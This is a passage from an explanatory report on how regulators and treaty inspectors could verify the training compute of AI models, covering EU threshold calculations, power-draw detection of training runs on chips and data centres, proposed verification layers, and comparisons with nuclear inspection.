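The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should estimate the total. One method starts from the model. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, a language model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters. For 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is

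*6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.*

The other method starts from the hardware, and multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed actually used. Suppose the developer had 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second (roughly an H100), and used 40% of their speed. The same total would take

*3.6 × 10²⁵ / (16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 5.6 million seconds,*

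or about 65 days. This model would be well above the EU's threshold but below those of California and New York.

An inspector would need different records for each figure.

| Figure | Records that could confirm it | Possible source of error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters | The weight files, about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter | Some models use only part of their parameters for each token |
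| 15 trillion tokens | Logs of the data fed to the model | The developer may have used the same data many times |
| 16,000 chips | Invoices, a chip register or a cloud provider's bills | Some chips may have done other work |
| 10¹⁵ operations per second | The chip maker's datasheet | Top speed depends on the number format |
| 65 days | Scheduling logs, electricity bills, or bills for 25 million chip-hours | The run may have stopped and restarted |
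| 40% use | Logs of training speed | Few records exist outside the company |

One model in the guidelines was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so an inspector who counted each token only once would have underestimated the model's training compute by a factor of 164.

The opposite error is possible with DeepSeek's V3. The company reported that the model has 671 billion parameters, uses about 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct total, which counts only the parameters used for each token, is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold, while counting every parameter gives about 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. The hardware method supports the lower figure. DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million chip-hours would yield about 10²⁵ FLOP at the chips' full speed for 16-bit numbers, so the lower figure implies that the chips ran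 at about a third of that speed, which is plausible.

Comparing the two methods can also expose a false report. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model claimed to have used only 4 trillion tokens, which would put it just under the EU's threshold at 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If bills showed 25 million chip-hours, the chips would have run at only about 11% of their top speed, and an inspector would ask why. The developer could reply that most of the chip-hours went to failed experiments, which don't count under the guidelines. To check that, the inspector would need the logs of those experiments too.

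The European Commission (2025) accepts estimates of training compute within 30%, since developers may have to make them before training ends. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

### Where training compute and capability diverge

Even an accurate computing total can be a poor guide to a model's abilities. One reason is distillation, which means training a model on an older model's answers. The European Commission counts the computing that produced those answers, unless they are publicly available, but not the computing that trained the older model. A small model can therefore gain some of a much larger model's abilities while staying under the threshold.

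Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, also complicates the count. Suppose the example model wrote 10 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trained it on 1 trillion of them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token and training takes six, so this stage would add about 10²⁵ FLOP, increasing the total by nearly 30%. Under EU guidance, the total includes this computation, even for discarded attempts, but an inspector who looked only at the original training data would miss it. An operation at this stage may also improve the model much more or much less than one in earlier training, so two models with the same total can have very different abilities.

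Computing done when a model is used doesn't count towards the threshold. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about 100 times as much computing as one that writes 500, and can often solve harder problems. Whoever runs the model chooses how long it reasons, long after the developer has reported its training compute.

Companies also build on each other's models. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the EU guidelines make a company that modifies a model responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. To apply this rule, an inspector has to know which model the company started from, and finding out may require the kind of fingerprint developed for tracing copied weights.

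The threshold is also becoming outdated, and there are reasons both to raise it and to lower it. The computing used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest training run would be only a tenth of the largest run 20 months later. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to exceed the EU's threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended 10²⁶ FLOP with regular reviews, according to Ansari.

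But more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, as it is for the limits on chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level on broad tests of ability with less computing than before. Regulators would then still have to test capabilities, but only to set the threshold, not to decide each case.

### Recognising training from one chip's power supply

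An inspector who doesn't trust a developer's records can measure the chips as they work. Training and inference (running a finished model for users) look alike to someone standing in a data centre, because both involve the same racks, but they use electricity differently. A chip that is training repeatedly makes predictions, calculates how to improve the model, and updates the parameters, while a chip running inference only makes predictions.

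In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether an outsider could recognise this pattern. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current 10 million times a second, in five-second traces. The 930 traces covered training and inference with 17 language models, as well as 25 other activities, including idling. Software then sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI computing.

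The classifier was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign that a chip was training a model was the parameter update, when the chip spends much of its time moving data and its current becomes less noisy. The accuracy barely changed when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, so a cheaper probe might be enough.

Accuracy of 97% from five seconds of data is impressive but too low for continuous monitoring. A day contains 17,280 five-second periods, so a 3% error rate would produce about 500 wrong labels per chip per day. An inspector would have to combine many readings before raising an alarm, and combining them helps less if the same activity keeps causing the same mistake.

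In November 2026, Kimpson tried a different approach, also on one H200, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The operator declares what the chip will do, and the inspector records the chip's supply current during that work. Software then flags any current that differs from the recorded pattern, so the inspector doesn't need to know in advance what every forbidden activity looks like.

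Kimpson recorded a chip's electric current for 23.4 hours, using one small language model. The permitted activities were reading users' prompts, writing answers and idling. To reduce false alarms, the system sounded an alarm only if it flagged three out of five successive five-second windows. It flagged all the ordinary training in a control test and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, but the chip was idle for nearly all of those hours. The test included less than half an hour of writing answers, too little to rule out six false alarms an hour during that activity.

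The alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. It sounded almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work, so an inspector would still have to find out what the chip had been doing.

The method depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left the reading of prompts out of the recordings, the system flagged all such reading. When the recordings covered only a few minutes of one session, it flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Inspectors would therefore need to record every declared activity over several days and watch while the operator carries it out. They should also run some known training from time to time, because a lack of alarms may mean the system is broken.

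### From one chip to a data centre

These experiments don't show that an inspector could monitor a data centre. The largest model Gargiulo and Kulp tested had 21 billion parameters and fitted on one chip, whereas leading models are trained on thousands of chips. A commercial service may also run many models for many kinds of customer, and each would add to the list of declared activities.

Small differences in set-up can change the result. Kimpson applied two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's software to his own recordings, made on the same type of chip. One version labelled 2.4% of the prompt reading as training, and the other labelled all of it. Earlier work with the chips' built-in sensors was about 98% accurate across nine types of chip, which suggests that the pattern is general. But the operator's software reports those readings, so an inspector who distrusts the operator can't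 rely on them.

Putting a probe on every chip would also produce a lot of data. At two bytes per reading, 16,000 probes like Gargiulo and Kulp's would produce 320 gigabytes a second, and keeping only one reading in 256 would reduce that to about 1.25 gigabytes a second. A meter on each rack or on the building's power supply would be simpler, and would take perhaps ten readings a second.

At that level inspectors can look for a slower rhythm. When many chips train a model together, they use more power while calculating and less while exchanging results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The software caught at least 96% of ordinary training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. That would still mean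 about three false alarms a day at one site, so the researchers also combined readings over a whole day.

Those results come from simulated power data. The researchers warn that other computing with a similar rhythm would cause false alarms. Detection rates have stayed high against most of the disguises researchers have tried but have fallen against some. Nobody has shown that detection would work against a determined government.

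### Two plans for verifying a treaty

If governments agreed to limit AI training, each would want evidence that the others were complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "layers" of checks that could provide this evidence for activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | What it would check | What exists now | What is missing |
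|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip did | Some features are already common | Designs that rival governments trust, and their adoption by chip makers |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips match the declared work | Designs on paper | Suitable devices and a way to analyse the data |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Ordinary meters and laboratory studies | Tamper-proof equipment and better models of power use |
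| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Working precedents | Evidence that staff would report |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Working precedents | A reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Any violation | Existing agencies | Evidence that other countries can check |

Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, which matters because several weak independent checks can together make detection likely. To use invented numbers, if each of six fully independent layers had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, there would be a 98% chance that at least one would detect it. But a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and the technical layers are not ready. If only the three layers that rely on people worked, and they all succeeded or failed together, the chance of detection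 would be just 50%.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) organises its plan by what governments would want to know: where the AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether tests of a model's abilities are genuine. If governments let them in, inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras right away, but most of the other methods need years of research.

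Scher and Thiergart suggest checking for large training runs through "compute accounting". An operator records what its chips did, and inspectors repeat some of the declared work to check that the results match. If the record is accurate, inspectors can subtract the declared work from the chips' total capacity and see whether enough is left for a forbidden run.

The limit determines how complete the account must be. The figures in the table are for chips like those in the earlier example, again assumed to run at 40% of top speed.

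| | 10²⁵ FLOP run | 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours needed | 6.9 million | 69 million |
| Share of a year's chip-hours at a site with 16,000 chips | 5% | 50% |
| Share at a site with 100,000 chips | 0.8% | 8% |

Inspectors could rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP at the larger site only if they accounted for more than 99% of its chip-hours. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to verify but would allow larger models.

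A power meter can help inspectors check the account, but it doesn't count operations directly, and the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on Nvidia's A100 showing that power readings alone could leave room for hidden work equal to 116% of everything the machine could do in the declared number format. If inspectors could also repeat the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9% in the best case. At the 16,000-chip site, the same percentage would leave room for about 3 × 10²⁵ hidden operations a year, so inspectors could rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations in a year, but not one of 10²⁵.

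Repeating the work also requires giving inspectors code and data that companies and governments want to keep secret. Both reports therefore call for small data centres that all sides trust to repeat the work without leaking anything, but nobody has built one for this purpose.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting what the chips can do. An operator could link 128 chips with fast connections but restrict the data that pass in and out of the group. Sending text to users takes little bandwidth, whereas exchanging updates in a large training run takes a great deal. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code, and the researchers think the restriction would require only small changes to existing technology. But it would hinder lawful training, so it suits sites that only serve finished models.

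### Sites that nobody declares

A meter is useless in a building that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies could help, supplemented by satellite images. Ansari notes that infrared images can also reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre, but other large computing facilities give off heat too.

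Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking the chips. A country can spread a training run over several modest buildings that don't look unusual from above, but only a few factories make advanced chips. Inspectors could record the chips as they leave the factory and follow them with visits or location checks. If they accounted for every chip, there would be none left for a secret data centre.

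Tracking chips from the factory would miss those sold before the system began, many of which smugglers may already have taken to unknown places. Exempting sites as small as 5,000 chips would also leave a large gap, because in the example above that many chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 58 days.

### Doubts about feasibility and the nuclear comparison

Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that those most needed for a treaty are the least developed. Cloud providers already keep billing records that could support a national law. Meters inside chips could count operations across many sites, but no version yet exists that rival governments could trust. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. By then chip production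 may have spread to more countries, making it harder to control.

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They think governments could verify many agreements soon if they were willing to admit inspectors, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether governments would let inspectors in. Governments have refused inspections before to protect commercial secrets, as the United States did over biological weapons.

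Supporters of AI treaties often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The comparison holds in some respects. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and come from few places, so inspectors can count them. The standard of proof can also be similar. Ansari argues that equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Kimpson compares an alarm from a power probe to an "anomaly" in nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. In both fields, countries can treat another country's refusal to cooperate as a warning.

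AI chips and models are very different from nuclear material, though. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics, whereas the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Inspectors can also wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium long after the work has stopped, but a chip carries no lasting sign of the model it trained. A government that finds diverted plutonium can secure it, but when it finds a forbidden model, copies may already be in several countries. Millions of people also use AI chips for ordinary purposes, so inspectors would have to separate forbidden work from a much larger volume of lawful work.

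Nuclear inspection itself had serious gaps for decades. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s but did not discover its secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the secret work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a complex they were already inspecting. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors broader access and requires countries to provide more information, but it binds only countries that accept it.
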